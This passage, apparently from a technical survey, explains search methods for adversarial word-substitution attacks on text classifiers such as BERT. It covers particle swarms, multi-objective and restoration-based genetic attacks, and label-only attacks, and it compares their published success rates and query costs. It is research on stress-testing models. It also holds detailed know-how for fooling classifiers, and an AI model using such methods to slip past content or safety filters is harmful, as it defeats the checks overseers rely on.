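In TextAttack, a mutation tests every available substitute at every position and keeps the best one for each. It then picks one of these at random, with larger gains more likely. This is much more thorough than the genetic attack's Perturb step, which tests substitutes for a single word, but it requires many more queries. According to Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries grows with iterations × particles × words × substitutes. With 20 iterations and 60 particles, a 20-word sentence with three substitutes per word gives a limit of 72,000 queries, compared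 with 3,600 for the genetic algorithm. Few attacks come near the limit, because most stop early and mutation doesn't happen every time.

### One update on "a terrible film"

In this example, the swarm for the invented review has only two particles. One is "a dreadful film", which scores 0.25 and is the swarm's best text. The other is "a terrible movie", which scores 0.20 and is that particle's own best text because the search has just begun.

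Suppose the second particle's velocity is 0.5 at "terrible" and −0.5 at "movie". Both words match the particle's own best and differ from the swarm's best, so the two I terms cancel under either sign convention. With ω = 0.8, the new velocities are 0.4 and −0.4, which the sigmoid converts to copying probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

The step towards the particle's own best text changes nothing, because that is already its current text. The particle has a 20% probability of taking the step towards "a dreadful film", and that step has four possible results.

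| First word | Second word | Result | Chance, if the step happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies "dreadful" | keeps "movie" | a dreadful movie | 36% | 0.61 |
| copies "dreadful" | copies "film" | a dreadful film | 24% | 0.25 |
| keeps "terrible" | keeps "movie" | a terrible movie | 24% | 0.20 |
| keeps "terrible" | copies "film" | a terrible film | 16% | 0.10 |

The move therefore flips the label about 7% of the time (0.20 × 0.36). Mutation is more likely to flip it. One word in three has changed, so a particle still at "a terrible movie" mutates with a probability of one third. The mutation would then test both "awful" and "dreadful" in place of "terrible" and find "a dreadful movie".

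### Copying from a stored text and crossover

Crossover in the genetic algorithm can make the same combination, but only from two texts in the current population. A useful text that produces no suitable child is usually lost in the next generation.

A swarm stores up to 61 texts: the best found by each particle and the best found by the whole swarm. If a particle moves to a worse text, it can still copy words back from its own best in a later iteration. Weak particles also stay in the search, whereas a genetic algorithm gives them fewer children. However, all the particles copy from the swarm's best, so they may gather around a text like "an awful movie" that does not lead to a successful attack. The low initial value of P₂ delays this.

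Like crossover, copying can separate substitutes that passed a check together. By default, TextAttack checks the constraints after each step and, if the text fails, retries the copying up to 20 times. If no attempt passes, the particle doesn't take the step.

### The success rates

Zang and colleagues tested three search methods, each with three sources of substitute words, on texts that a bidirectional LSTM or BERT had classified correctly. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the target label. This makes SNLI harder to attack, because only one of its two wrong labels counts as a success. All figures are percentages.

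| Substitutes | Search | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with language model | Genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| Embedding with language model | Greedy | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| Embedding with language model | Swarm* | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 |
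| WordNet | Greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| WordNet | Swarm | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| Sememes | Genetic* | 96.9 | 78.5 | 50.9 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 53.1 |
| Sememes | Greedy | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |
| Sememes | Swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

The two rows with asterisks are identical in all six columns, almost certainly because of a copying error. The figures probably belong to the swarm with embedding substitutes, because sememes beat WordNet in all twelve greedy and swarm comparisons, but the printed genetic row for sememes is below the WordNet one in three of six columns. This attribution is only a guess, and neither row is reliable enough to support an argument.

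Only the WordNet rows, therefore, give a sound comparison between the swarm and the genetic algorithm. The swarm did better in all six settings, by 2.5 points (BERT on SST-2) to 10.4 points (the LSTM on SNLI). Yoo and colleagues later made the missing comparison, running both algorithms with HowNet substitutes under stricter constraints. With BERT, the swarm led by 7.3 points on Yelp, 2.4 on MR and 0.1 on SNLI.

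The table also shows the effect of the search separately from that of the substitutes. Against BERT on SST-2, greedy search with WordNet succeeded on 64.6% of the texts. Replacing WordNet with sememes raised this to 74.8%, and replacing greedy search with the swarm raised it to 91.2%, so the search accounts for about 16 of the 27 points gained. Against the LSTM on the same dataset, the same two changes added 14 and 6 points, so the substitutes mattered more.

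The greedy search in these tests was a weak baseline because it ranks the words only once, as PWWS does. When Liu and colleagues ran plain greedy search with sememe substitutes, it came within about four points of the swarm in all six of the same settings. Against that baseline, the swarm would probably have lost most of its 12- to 18-point lead in attacks on BERT.

Particle swarm optimisation achieved its higher success rates without changing many more words than greedy search. With sememe-based substitution against BERT, it changed 3.7% of the words on IMDB, 8.2% on SST-2 and 11.7% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%, 8.1% and 10.1% for greedy search. People still gave the original label to 72.0% of a sample of its SST-2 examples against BERT, compared with 90.0% of unchanged sentences.

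Liu and colleagues also ran the swarm ten times in each of the six settings, which indicates how much its randomness matters. The standard deviation of the success rate was always less than half a percentage point. Their average success rates were within 0.6 points of the published ones for the LSTM, but 1.8 to 3.9 points lower for BERT. Chance variation between runs is too small to explain the BERT gaps, but the choice of texts might explain them, since Liu and colleagues attacked every suitable test text instead of a sample.

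### Smaller swarms and fewer iterations

Zang and colleagues compared the swarm with the genetic algorithm again, varying first the maximum number of iterations and then the population size. The swarm had the higher success rate throughout, and its lead was largest when these limits were tightest. They took this as evidence that the swarm is efficient.

An iteration of the swarm tests more texts than a generation of the genetic algorithm. On a 17-word SST-2 sentence with 11 sememe substitutes per word, one swarm mutation can test 187 texts, while one genetic mutation tests the 11 substitutes for a single word. The swarm can therefore make many more queries under the same limits on iterations and population, and the difference matters most when there are few iterations.

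The query counts of Yoo and colleagues are a fairer measure of efficiency, and they are mixed. With HowNet substitutes against BERT, the swarm used 62,346 queries per successful attack on Yelp, compared with 11,015 for the genetic algorithm. On the short SNLI texts it used 398, compared with 477. A thorough mutation is cheap when there are few words to test, and it often finds the label flip straight away. (Beam search usually reached nearly the same success rates with far fewer queries than the swarm.)

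### Later swarms

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, changed three parts of the swarm:

- **Starting velocities:** many come from a Lévy flight, a random walk that mixes short steps with occasional very long ones. The aim is a more varied first swarm.
- **Inertia weight:** each particle has its own weight, which depends on its score, instead of one that falls steadily for all of them.
- **Mutation:** the particle always takes the best single-word change available, instead of drawing one at random.

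TextAttack's version of LEAP adds a fourth difference by scaling the copying probabilities to add up to 1 across the sentence, so about one word changes per step. In the original swarm, each word has an independent probability of being copied, so a particle can copy half a sentence at once.

LEAP succeeded on 79.1% of texts on average over three datasets and three victim models, compared with 73.0% for the swarm of Zang and colleagues. The two methods searched different spaces, because LEAP took its substitutes from WordNet and the older swarm used HowNet. Xiao and colleagues justify the switch partly by arguing that HowNet gives too small a search space, but Zang and colleagues counted the substitutes and found more in HowNet than in WordNet. WordNet's shorter lists should have made LEAP's task harder, but the only constraints that Xiao and colleagues name are a stop-word filter and a limit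 on the share of words changed, so LEAP may have had more freedom in other ways.

Their tests on BERT with parts of LEAP switched off are more useful, because the last three rows below differ only in the search. The last column gives the time per successful attack.

| Version | IMDB | AG News | Lines of poetry | Time, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of Zang and colleagues | 91.3% | 69.6% | 65.8% | 178 s |
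| LEAP, new starting velocities only | 91.6% | 71.2% | 69.0% | 123 s |
| With the new inertia weight as well | 91.6% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 100 s |
| Full LEAP | 92.2% | 81.2% | 71.4% | 70 s |

The new inertia weight and mutation together added 10 points on AG News but less than one on IMDB, where there was little room to improve. The gain on poetry was 2.4 points, on a test set of only 104 lines. Xiao and colleagues didn't include a comparison with plain greedy search using the same substitutes, which would be useful because the new mutation is itself a round of greedy search. The two baselines they call greedy were CheckList, a set of behavioural tests, and an attack that misspells words.

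One of LEAP's successes shows the wrong-sense problem again. In a news item about the financial site TheStreet.com, LEAP replaced "Business Week" with "job Week" and "Web site" with "vane site", though a vane and a web are synonyms only as parts of a feather. BERT's label changed from science and technology to business with 99.8% confidence.

Other later work also tends to change both the substitutes and the search. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) replaces words with others that a reader can trace back through a chain of associations, and it adapts the swarm to look for short chains. A high success rate there could come from either change. *A Word-Level Adversarial Attack Method Based on Sememes* (Chen, Sun and Palade, 2024) keeps sememes but uses a quantum-behaved swarm, in which particles have no velocity and each new position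 is drawn at random around the best ones. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) offers a cleaner comparison because its attack, HydraText, uses sememe substitutes when it has access to the classifier's scores, as does the swarm attack it is compared with.

A swarm can also keep its original continuous form if it moves through an embedding space instead of choosing words. *Was it Slander?* (2024) tried this on a different problem, finding an input that makes a generative language model produce a given output. With 350 minutes for each method, a genetic algorithm that edited the text directly beat the swarm by up to 10 percentage points. The two methods searched different spaces, so the gap may be due more to the difficulty of turning embedding vectors back into words than to the swarm itself.

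## Evolving for fewer and less visible changes

The genetic algorithms and swarms described so far maximise the probability of a wrong class. Used alone, that score does not favour changing two words over ten, or undoing an unnecessary swap.

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, the paper that introduced HydraText, plots how four IMDB reviews change as the greedy search from PWWS raises BERT's wrong-class score. The number of changed words climbs quickly, and similarity to the original falls. The sample is small and each curve follows a single search, so the plots don't prove that the same score could have been reached with fewer changes or greater similarity.

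One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for every changed word, as Singh and colleagues suggest for improving GAversary. But the right penalty is hard to choose. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, the search would reject a swap that adds 0.04 to the score, even if that swap flips the label. Multi-objective search avoids this problem by keeping the goals separate.

### Pareto dominance

One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are three candidates from the invented review "a terrible film".

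| Text | Wrong-class probability | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| an awful film | 0.30 | 1 |
| a dreadful film | 0.25 | 1 |
| a dreadful movie | 0.61 | 2 |

"An awful film" dominates "a dreadful film" because it scores higher with the same number of changes. Neither "an awful film" nor "a dreadful movie" dominates the other, because "an awful film" changes fewer words but "a dreadful movie" scores higher. These two texts form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

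An attacker needs only one text, and some of the front is useless. "An awful film" is on it but doesn't fool the model.

### Evolving a set of trade-offs

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, maximise three objectives:

- the absolute change in the classifier's output probability
- the word overlap with the original, which is (W − k) ÷ (W + k) for a text of W words with k substitutes
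- the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from InferSent, a sentence encoder

Replacing two words in a 20-word sentence gives an overlap of 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82. The first objective ignores whether the model's confidence in the right label rises or falls, so it also rewards a text that raises that confidence.

The search works as follows:

1. Find the important words with InferSent, without querying the victim model, and look up their embedding neighbours. Take 64 random combinations of these swaps as the first population.
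2. Choose parents in contests between texts. A text wins if it is at least as good as its opponent on all three objectives. Otherwise, the winner is the text with fewer others near it in the trade-off, which keeps the population varied.
3. Cut both parents at a random point and exchange the parts. Mutate the children with embedding neighbours, or with a network trained to reproduce its input, whose runner-up outputs usually differ from the input by one or two words.
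4. Pool parents and children and keep the best 64, starting with the texts that no other dominates. This step comes from NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective algorithm.
5. Stop after 60 generations, or earlier if the population stops changing.

A combined mode also adds typing errors to half the population.

The result is a set of texts, and Mathai and colleagues pick the one with the highest value of

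(word overlap × sentence similarity) ÷ (language-model loss)^1.2

where a lower loss means more fluent text. Suppose one 20-word candidate changes one word, with a similarity of 0.90 and a loss of 6, and another changes two words, with a similarity of 0.96 and a loss of 5. The formula gives 0.095 and 0.114, so it picks the text with two changes. With an exponent of 0.1 it would pick the other one. The arbitrary weighting that a penalty requires has therefore only moved to the end of the search. The formula also leaves out whether the text fools the model, so it makes sense only for texts that already do.

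The baseline was DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack. The last two columns give the average number of words replaced, with the combined mode in the final one. (The ELMo model is an LSTM that receives word vectors adjusted to their context.)

| Victim model and dataset | DeepWordBug success | Words only | Words and typos | Replaced by DeepWordBug | Replaced by combined mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
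| Character LSTM, SST-2 | 42.3% | 63.7% | 73.7% | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Word LSTM, SST-2 | 52.2% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| ELMo LSTM, SST-2 | 37.3% | 39.8% | 59.8% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Character LSTM, IMDB | 14.7% | 34.8% | 39.5% | 19.6 | 11.2 |
| Word LSTM, IMDB | 24.9% | 23.6% | 42.7% | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| ELMo LSTM, IMDB | 14.7% | 22.7% | 27.2% | 19.7 | 12.2 |

The average word overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.75 on SST-2 and from 0.76 to 0.83 on IMDB. But without typos, the attack did slightly worse than DeepWordBug against both word-level LSTMs, and DeepWordBug is a weak baseline because it can't revise its edits. The single-objective genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues reached a 97% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB, though in a different set-up. Choosing words without querying the victim model probably hurt the attack most on long reviews. Mathai and colleagues give no query counts, but 64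 texts over up to 60 generations imply several thousand queries.

They also showed pairs of original and changed texts to 34 students and researchers, who gave 831 responses. In 94% of cases the readers gave both texts the same label, and in 85% they judged the meaning to be the same. The changed texts scored 3.2 out of 5 for naturalness and the originals 3.5. The abstract describes the 94% as cases in which users could not tell the texts apart, but the figure measures only whether they gave both texts the same label. Seeing both versions together may also have encouraged readers to label them alike.

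### HydraText and its single answer

HydraText defines its objectives so that the search leaves at most one successful text:

- **f₁:** 1 if the text fools the model, and otherwise the usual score, 1 − p(y | x′)
- **f₂:** minus the number of changed words
- **f₃:** the cosine similarity to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder

Dominance depends on f₁ and f₂, and f₃ only breaks ties. All successful texts have the same f₁, so the one with the fewest changes dominates the rest. The population can therefore hold only one successful text, and at most one text for each number of changed words.

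1. Start with the original text as the whole population.
2. Pick a text from the population at random and make three children, one with each of the moves from local search (insert, delete and exchange). HydraText picks each move at random instead of testing them all.
3. Add each child unless an existing text dominates it, and remove every text that is no better than the child on f₁ and f₂.
4. Stop after 2,000 generations, or once the search has tried every single-step change to the text with the highest f₁.

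Three children per generation set a limit of 6,000 queries.

In the three-word example, the population may contain the original, "an awful film" and "an awful movie". An exchange then produces "a dreadful movie", which flips the label and replaces "an awful movie". "An awful film" stays, although it fails, because a successful text with fewer changes might descend from it. On a longer review, the search finds smaller attacks this way after its first success.

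The HydraText experiments followed the same rules as the local-search tests by Liu and colleagues, including the 25% limit on changed words, and used at most 5,000 texts per model. These are the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99.3% | 5.8% | 0.787 | 221 |
| IMDB | Particle swarm | 99.9% | 4.5% | 0.771 | 2,912 |
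| IMDB | HydraText | 100.0% | 3.7% | 0.851 | 1,324 |
| MR | TextFooler | 78.6% | 14.7% | 0.597 | 128 |
| MR | Particle swarm | 84.6% | 11.2% | 0.615 | 502 |
| MR | HydraText | 86.1% | 10.8% | 0.702 | 272 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 57.5% | 12.9% | 0.647 | 338 |
| AG News | Particle swarm | 66.4% | 13.6% | 0.605 | 5,126 |
| AG News | HydraText | 75.0% | 11.7% | 0.676 | 1,357 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.547 | 69 |
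| SNLI | Particle swarm | 91.9% | 11.3% | 0.444 | 141 |
| SNLI | HydraText | 92.2% | 10.3% | 0.607 | 125 |

On MR, the share of words HydraText changed was just 0.4 percentage points lower than for the swarm attack, which uses the same sememe substitutes. That is less than a tenth of a word in a 20-word sentence. Similarity rose much more, from 0.615 to 0.702, so the gain on short texts came mostly from closer substitutes. Part of the gain may come from HydraText continuing to search after its first success, while the other attacks stop there.

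Making smaller changes didn't lower the success rate in these four tests. The 25% limit partly explains this, because an attack that changes too many words fails automatically. HydraText had the highest success rate in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but TextFooler's was almost three points higher against a CNN on AG News. HydraText's main drawback is the number of queries it needs, which was six times as many as TextFooler on IMDB.

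### HydraText with label-only access

Without probabilities, HydraText can't compute f₁ for a text that fails. It uses the number of changed words instead, on the reasoning that a text with more changes is probably closer to the decision boundary. A successful text gets an f₁ of infinity.

For failed texts, f₁ now favours more changes and f₂ fewer, so two failed texts with different numbers of changes never dominate each other. For each number of changes, the population keeps only the failed text most similar to the original. A successful text removes every failed text with at least as many changes.

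The baseline for HydraText was the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, which starts from a heavily changed text that already fools the model. Against BERT on AG News, HydraText succeeded on 96.3% of texts and changed 8.7% of the words, compared with 91.3% and 11.9% for the baseline. Its texts were also more similar to the originals (0.729 against 0.693), but it used more queries (3,804 against 3,425). HydraText had the higher success rate in all 15 settings and used 19.5% more queries on average.

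Surprisingly, this 96.3% is well above the 75.0% that HydraText reached on the same task with probabilities available. The label-only runs chose substitutes using synonyms instead of sememes, which probably explains the difference.

### What readers noticed

For the human study, five film fans labelled 400 texts from attacks on BERT with MR reviews, and a majority vote decided each label. They also rated how natural the texts sounded, from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written).

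| Attack | Validity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only genetic attack | 62.96% | 2.96 |
| Particle swarm | 66.67% | 3.18 |
| HydraText | 77.78% | 3.59 |

The readers did notice a difference. For example, where a review praised "a solid performance", HydraText wrote "a dependable performance" and the swarm wrote "a much performance". Still, the readers' label no longer matched the original label for more than a fifth of HydraText's examples. The results include no scores for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how much of this was ordinary disagreement.

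The sample size is also unclear. The three validity figures equal 21/27, 18/27 and 17/27, which can't come from a total of exactly 400 texts. With 27 texts per attack, HydraText's lead over the swarm would be three texts, which could easily be chance. With 135 per attack, or 405 in all, the lead would be 15 texts, just enough for statistical significance. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* reports no significance test.

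### Restoring one word at a time

An attack can also find any successful text first and then undo as many changes as possible. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, do this with a method called TAMPERS:

1. For each word, find the substitute that most lowers the probability of the true class, choosing from up to 50 WordNet and HowNet candidates.
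2. Apply these substitutes in order of their effect until the label flips. If it never flips, the attack fails.
3. Restore the least important of the changed words.
4. Run a genetic algorithm on the words that are still changed, looking for other substitutes that fool the model.
5. If it succeeds, return to step 3. If it fails, stop and return the last successful text.

The genetic algorithm has a population of 10 and runs for up to 100 generations. A candidate's fitness is the drop in the true class's probability, or 1 if the label flips. The top 20% survive unchanged, and the top half supply parents for uniform crossover, with occasional random mutations. The outer loop tracks the number of changed words, so the fitness function doesn't include it.

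The final text isn't always minimal, because TAMPERS restores words in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, even though restoring a different word might have worked. On "a terrible film", step 2 gets stuck at "an awful movie", as PWWS does, so the genetic algorithm never runs. The greedy start therefore determines the success rate, and the genetic algorithm affects only which words are changed.

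Each cell below gives the success rate against BERT, the share of words changed, and the similarity on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.1%, 8.7%, 91.4 | 98.2%, 5.1%, 87.9 | 96.5%, 6.6%, 91.7 | 99.6%, 2.3%, 93.5 |
| Yelp | 94.0%, 10.6%, 88.5 | 94.3%, 7.5%, 87.9 | 93.9%, 6.8%, 89.7 | 95.9%, 4.3%, 89.1 |
| MR | 92.8%, 18.7%, 83.6 | 84.8%, 14.5%, 84.9 | 88.3%, 14.8%, 84.1 | 93.4%, 9.6%, 86.3 |
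| SST-2 | 94.5%, 17.2%, 83.9 | 85.6%, 15.2%, 84.0 | 92.5%, 14.0%, 85.0 | 93.5%, 10.1%, 84.9 |

TAMPERS changed far fewer words, but similarity to the original text hardly improved, and BERT-Attack scored slightly better on similarity on Yelp and SST-2. When an attack may change only a few words, each change has to shift the classifier's output more. TAMPERS flipped the label of one review by changing "a good film" to "a harmless film", and that of another partly by changing "a masterful production" to "a tyrannical preparation".

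In a separate test on 250 MR sentences, TAMPERS succeeded on 89.7% and changed 8.3% of the words, while the particle swarm succeeded on 93.8% and changed 20.3%. On IMDB, TAMPERS took 98 seconds per text, compared with 1,495 for the swarm and 2,477 for the 2018 genetic attack. Zhao and colleagues report these running times instead of query counts, but they acknowledge that restarting the genetic algorithm after every restoration takes many queries. One failed run can use about 800, since it tests eight new texts in each of 100 generations.

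Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, avoid the fixed order by restoring words at random. A changed word returns to its original form with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^I), where I measures how much the classifier relies on the word. That is 50% for a word with no influence and 12% for one with I = 2. The search then accepts or rejects the new text at random, favouring those with a high value of

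(1 − p(y | x′)) × similarity to the original

Adding this procedure to five other attacks on AG News, including TextFooler and the particle swarm, made each of them change fewer words. Restoration needn't lower the success rate, because the attacker can always keep the text that already worked. But it takes time. On a dataset of short emotional messages, the full attack took 56 seconds per text against a BERT-type model, compared with 0.7 seconds for PWWS.

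The published figures aren't comparable enough to rank these designs. PWWS, a baseline in three of the studies, succeeded against BERT on 98.2% of IMDB reviews in the tests by Zhao and colleagues but on 62.4% in the HydraText tests. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* that the search space strongly affects success, efficiency and visibility, so a low perturbation rate may result as much from the list of substitutes as from the search.

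## Search when the model reveals only its predicted label

With label-only access, four of the five changed versions of "a terrible film" get the same label as the original, and only "a dreadful movie" flips it. A search that relies on increasing scores therefore has nothing to guide it. An attacker can try all five texts here, but not the trillion variants of a 20-word sentence.

Labels are more useful once the attacker has a text that fools the model, because the attacker can then check whether each further edit keeps the label flipped. The attacker can also measure the text's similarity to the original without querying the model. Most label-only attacks therefore start with a heavily changed text that already fools the model, then edit it to be closer to the original while keeping the label flipped.

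### Damage first, then repair

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, by Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, introduced this reversal in 2020. The attack works as follows:

1. Pick 30% of the positions at random. Replace the words there one after another, each with a random choice from its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, leaving out those with a different part of speech. Stop when the label flips.
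2. Put each original word back on its own. Note which of these restorations leave the label flipped, and how similar each resulting text is to the original.
3. Restore those words permanently, starting with the one that gave the highest similarity, and stop just before the label would flip back.
4. Mutate the text once at each position that is still changed, which gives the first population. A mutation tries the original word and, if that undoes the flip, tries every synonym and keeps the most similar text that still fools the model.
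5. Draw two parents, mix their words at random to make children, drop children that no longer fool the model, and mutate the rest. Repeat for up to 100 generations with a population of 30, always keeping the most similar text.

Fitness here is a text's similarity to the original, which the attacker computes with the Universal Sentence Encoder, whereas the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues used the probability of the wrong class. A text's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^similarity, so fitness has little influence on selection. A text with a similarity of 0.9 is only 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.7.

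On the three-word review (ignoring the 30% limit), the random start changes both words and picks "dreadful" half the time, which gives "a dreadful movie". Otherwise it produces "an awful movie" and has to start again. Restoring either original word in "a dreadful movie" would undo the flip, so the repair stage changes nothing.

The table compares the attack with TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities. Each cell gives the success rate against BERT, calculated from its accuracy after the attack, and the share of words changed.

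| Dataset | Label-only genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.4%, 10.7% | 86.6%, 16.7% |
| AG News | 93.8%, 12.2% | 86.7%, 22.0% |
| Yahoo questions | 89.9%, 4.5% | 77.0%, 17.7% |
| Yelp | 94.6%, 6.4% | 93.2%, 13.9% |
| IMDB | 98.8%, 3.1% | 85.0%, 6.1% |
| SNLI | 94.2%, 16.7% | 95.5%, 18.5% |

Maheshwary and colleagues' attack did better with less information partly because it used far more queries. In *LeapAttack*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that it needed 1,905 queries on MR and 10,431 on Yelp before it stopped improving against BERT, 11 to 13 times as many as TextFooler used. The constraints also differ. TextFooler rejects any swap that falls below a similarity threshold, while Maheshwary and colleagues maximise similarity without a minimum and discard only texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

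They also tested the attack with parts switched off. On IMDB, the random start alone changed 20.1% of the words. Adding only the stage that restores original words reduced this to 6.0%, adding only the genetic algorithm reduced it to 4.2%, and adding both reduced it to 3.1%. The two stages overlap because every mutation in the genetic algorithm first tries the original word. However, the genetic algorithm took at least five times as long without the restoration stage.

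### Estimating a direction from labels

A population requires many queries because each member's label must be checked separately. *TextHoaxer* (2022) instead keeps a single text and represents its changes as a matrix with one column per word. Each column is the vector in the embedding space from the original word to its substitute, or zero if the word is unchanged. The search adjusts the matrix to raise similarity while keeping the vectors short and most columns at zero. It tests random directions in the embedding space to find which adjustments help.

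Many of those directions don't lead to any available substitute, which is the weakness that LeapAttack addresses. It also starts from a random text that fools the model and restores what it can. Then, for each word that is still changed, it samples k = 5 synonyms and queries the model with each one in place. A synonym gets a mark μ of +1 if the label stays flipped and −1 if it flips back. The estimated direction is

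g = (1 ÷ (k − 1)) × sum of (μ − average μ) × d

where d is the arrow from the current word to the sampled synonym. Suppose three of the five synonyms keep the label flipped. The average mark is 0.2, so these three arrows get a weight of 0.8 and the other two get −1.2. LeapAttack then chooses the synonym whose arrow points most nearly along g. Finally, it rebuilds the text from the original, adding the new substitutes one at a time until the label flips.

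If all five synonyms give the same result, every weight is zero and the word stays unchanged. The estimate is therefore informative only near the decision boundary, and restoring words first brings the text close to it. Against a CNN on IMDB, LeapAttack changed 2.9% of the words. It changed 4.5% when it picked synonyms at random instead of following g, and 13.6% when it skipped the restoration.

Ye and colleagues ran the three attacks on BERT until each stopped improving. Each cell gives the share of words changed and the number of queries.

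| Dataset | Label-only genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 13.4%, 1,905 | 11.8%, 800 | 10.4%, 750 |
| AG News | 12.8%, 7,137 | 15.7%, 1,400 | 10.9%, 2,572 |
| Yahoo questions | 5.9%, 6,263 | 6.7%, 1,500 | 4.9%, 1,812 |
| Yelp | 7.1%, 10,431 | 9.3%, 1,381 | 6.0%, 2,908 |
| IMDB | 3.3%, 10,004 | 4.9%, 1,416 | 2.9%, 2,795 |

TextHoaxer was fast but, except on MR, changed more words than the genetic attack. All three attacks have the same success rate here (98.8% on MR) because they share one random start, and the repair can't turn a failed start into a success. Against a CNN, the random start replaced 39% of the words in MR sentences and 44% in AG News items.

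### Learning which words matter

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ranks words by importance using labels alone. It swaps words in a text that already fools the model, because a single swap there often flips the label back, which shows that the word mattered. A single swap in the original text rarely changes the label, so it reveals little.

TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every candidate word at every position, all starting at zero. After each move it updates the weights of the words involved, using a reward r of 0.5:

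- If the text still fools the model, the new word gains r and the old word loses 2r. The position's total falls, marking it as less important.
- If the label flips back, the new word loses r and the old word gains 2r. The position's total rises.

Suppose the attack has reached "a dreadful movie" and tries "awful" in place of "dreadful". The label flips back to negative, so the score for "awful" drops to −0.5, the score for "dreadful" rises to 1.0, and the position's total becomes 0.5. The next move tests the first word with 43% probability and "movie" with 57%.

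The search keeps four texts at once. It tries to restore or replace up to five low-weight words at a time and accepts the result if the model still misclassifies the text. It sometimes combines two texts, choosing each word by its weight. The fitness of a successful text is the share of words left unchanged, so the attack doesn't need a sentence encoder.

Yu and colleagues compared TextHacker with four other attacks on BERT, two of which had access to the model's probabilities. They allowed four synonyms per word and 2,000 queries per text (500 on SNLI), and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 25% of the words.

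| Dataset | Label-only genetic attack | TextHoaxer | TextHacker | 2018 genetic attack, with scores | Particle swarm, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 54.7% | 52.0% | 63.2% | 40.5% | 45.8% |
| IMDB | 77.0% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% |
| MR | 65.8% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| Yelp | 57.1% | 58.3% | 63.2% | 36.6% | 47.9% |
| Yahoo questions | 82.0% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
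| SNLI | 57.2% | 61.0% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 70.7% |

The label-only attacks differ in success rate because those that repair their text more efficiently get more texts under the 25% limit before the queries run out. The two score-based attacks did badly on long reviews because 2,000 queries are too few for them. Their success rates on IMDB rose rapidly when Yu and colleagues raised the query budget.

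The weight table mainly reduces the number of changes. Without it, the success rate on IMDB fell only from 81.5% to 79.6%, but the share of words changed rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. TextHacker leaves similarity out of its fitness, so its IMDB texts were less similar to the originals than TextHoaxer's (82.3 against 85.8 out of 100), even though TextHoaxer changed more words.

### A better order for restoring words

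The genetic attack and LeapAttack set the order of restoration once and stop at the first word that would undo the flip. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, point out that each restoration changes the text, so the order soon goes out of date. HQA-Attack recalculates the order after every restored word. If restoring the best candidate would undo the flip, it tries the next one, and it stops only when no single word can be restored without undoing the flip. With ten changed words, this can take up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 queries, compared with at most 20 for a fixed order.

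HQA-Attack then looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed. For each word, it tests five random synonyms on the model and chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original while still flipping the label. It then samples five neighbours of that synonym and estimates which direction in the embedding space increases similarity. This estimate uses only the sentence encoder, so it takes no queries to the model. Finally, HQA-Attack picks a synonym in that direction that keeps the label flipped.

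Each cell below gives the share of words an attack changed with a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT, then the similarity to the original out of 100.

| Dataset | Label-only genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.5%, 62.5 | 11.9%, 67.3 | 14.6%, 61.6 | 11.1%, 74.2 |
| AG News | 17.8%, 60.5 | 15.8%, 63.2 | 16.1%, 62.6 | 11.0%, 73.8 |
| Yelp | 10.4%, 71.9 | 9.6%, 73.8 | 9.9%, 72.7 | 6.8%, 81.9 |
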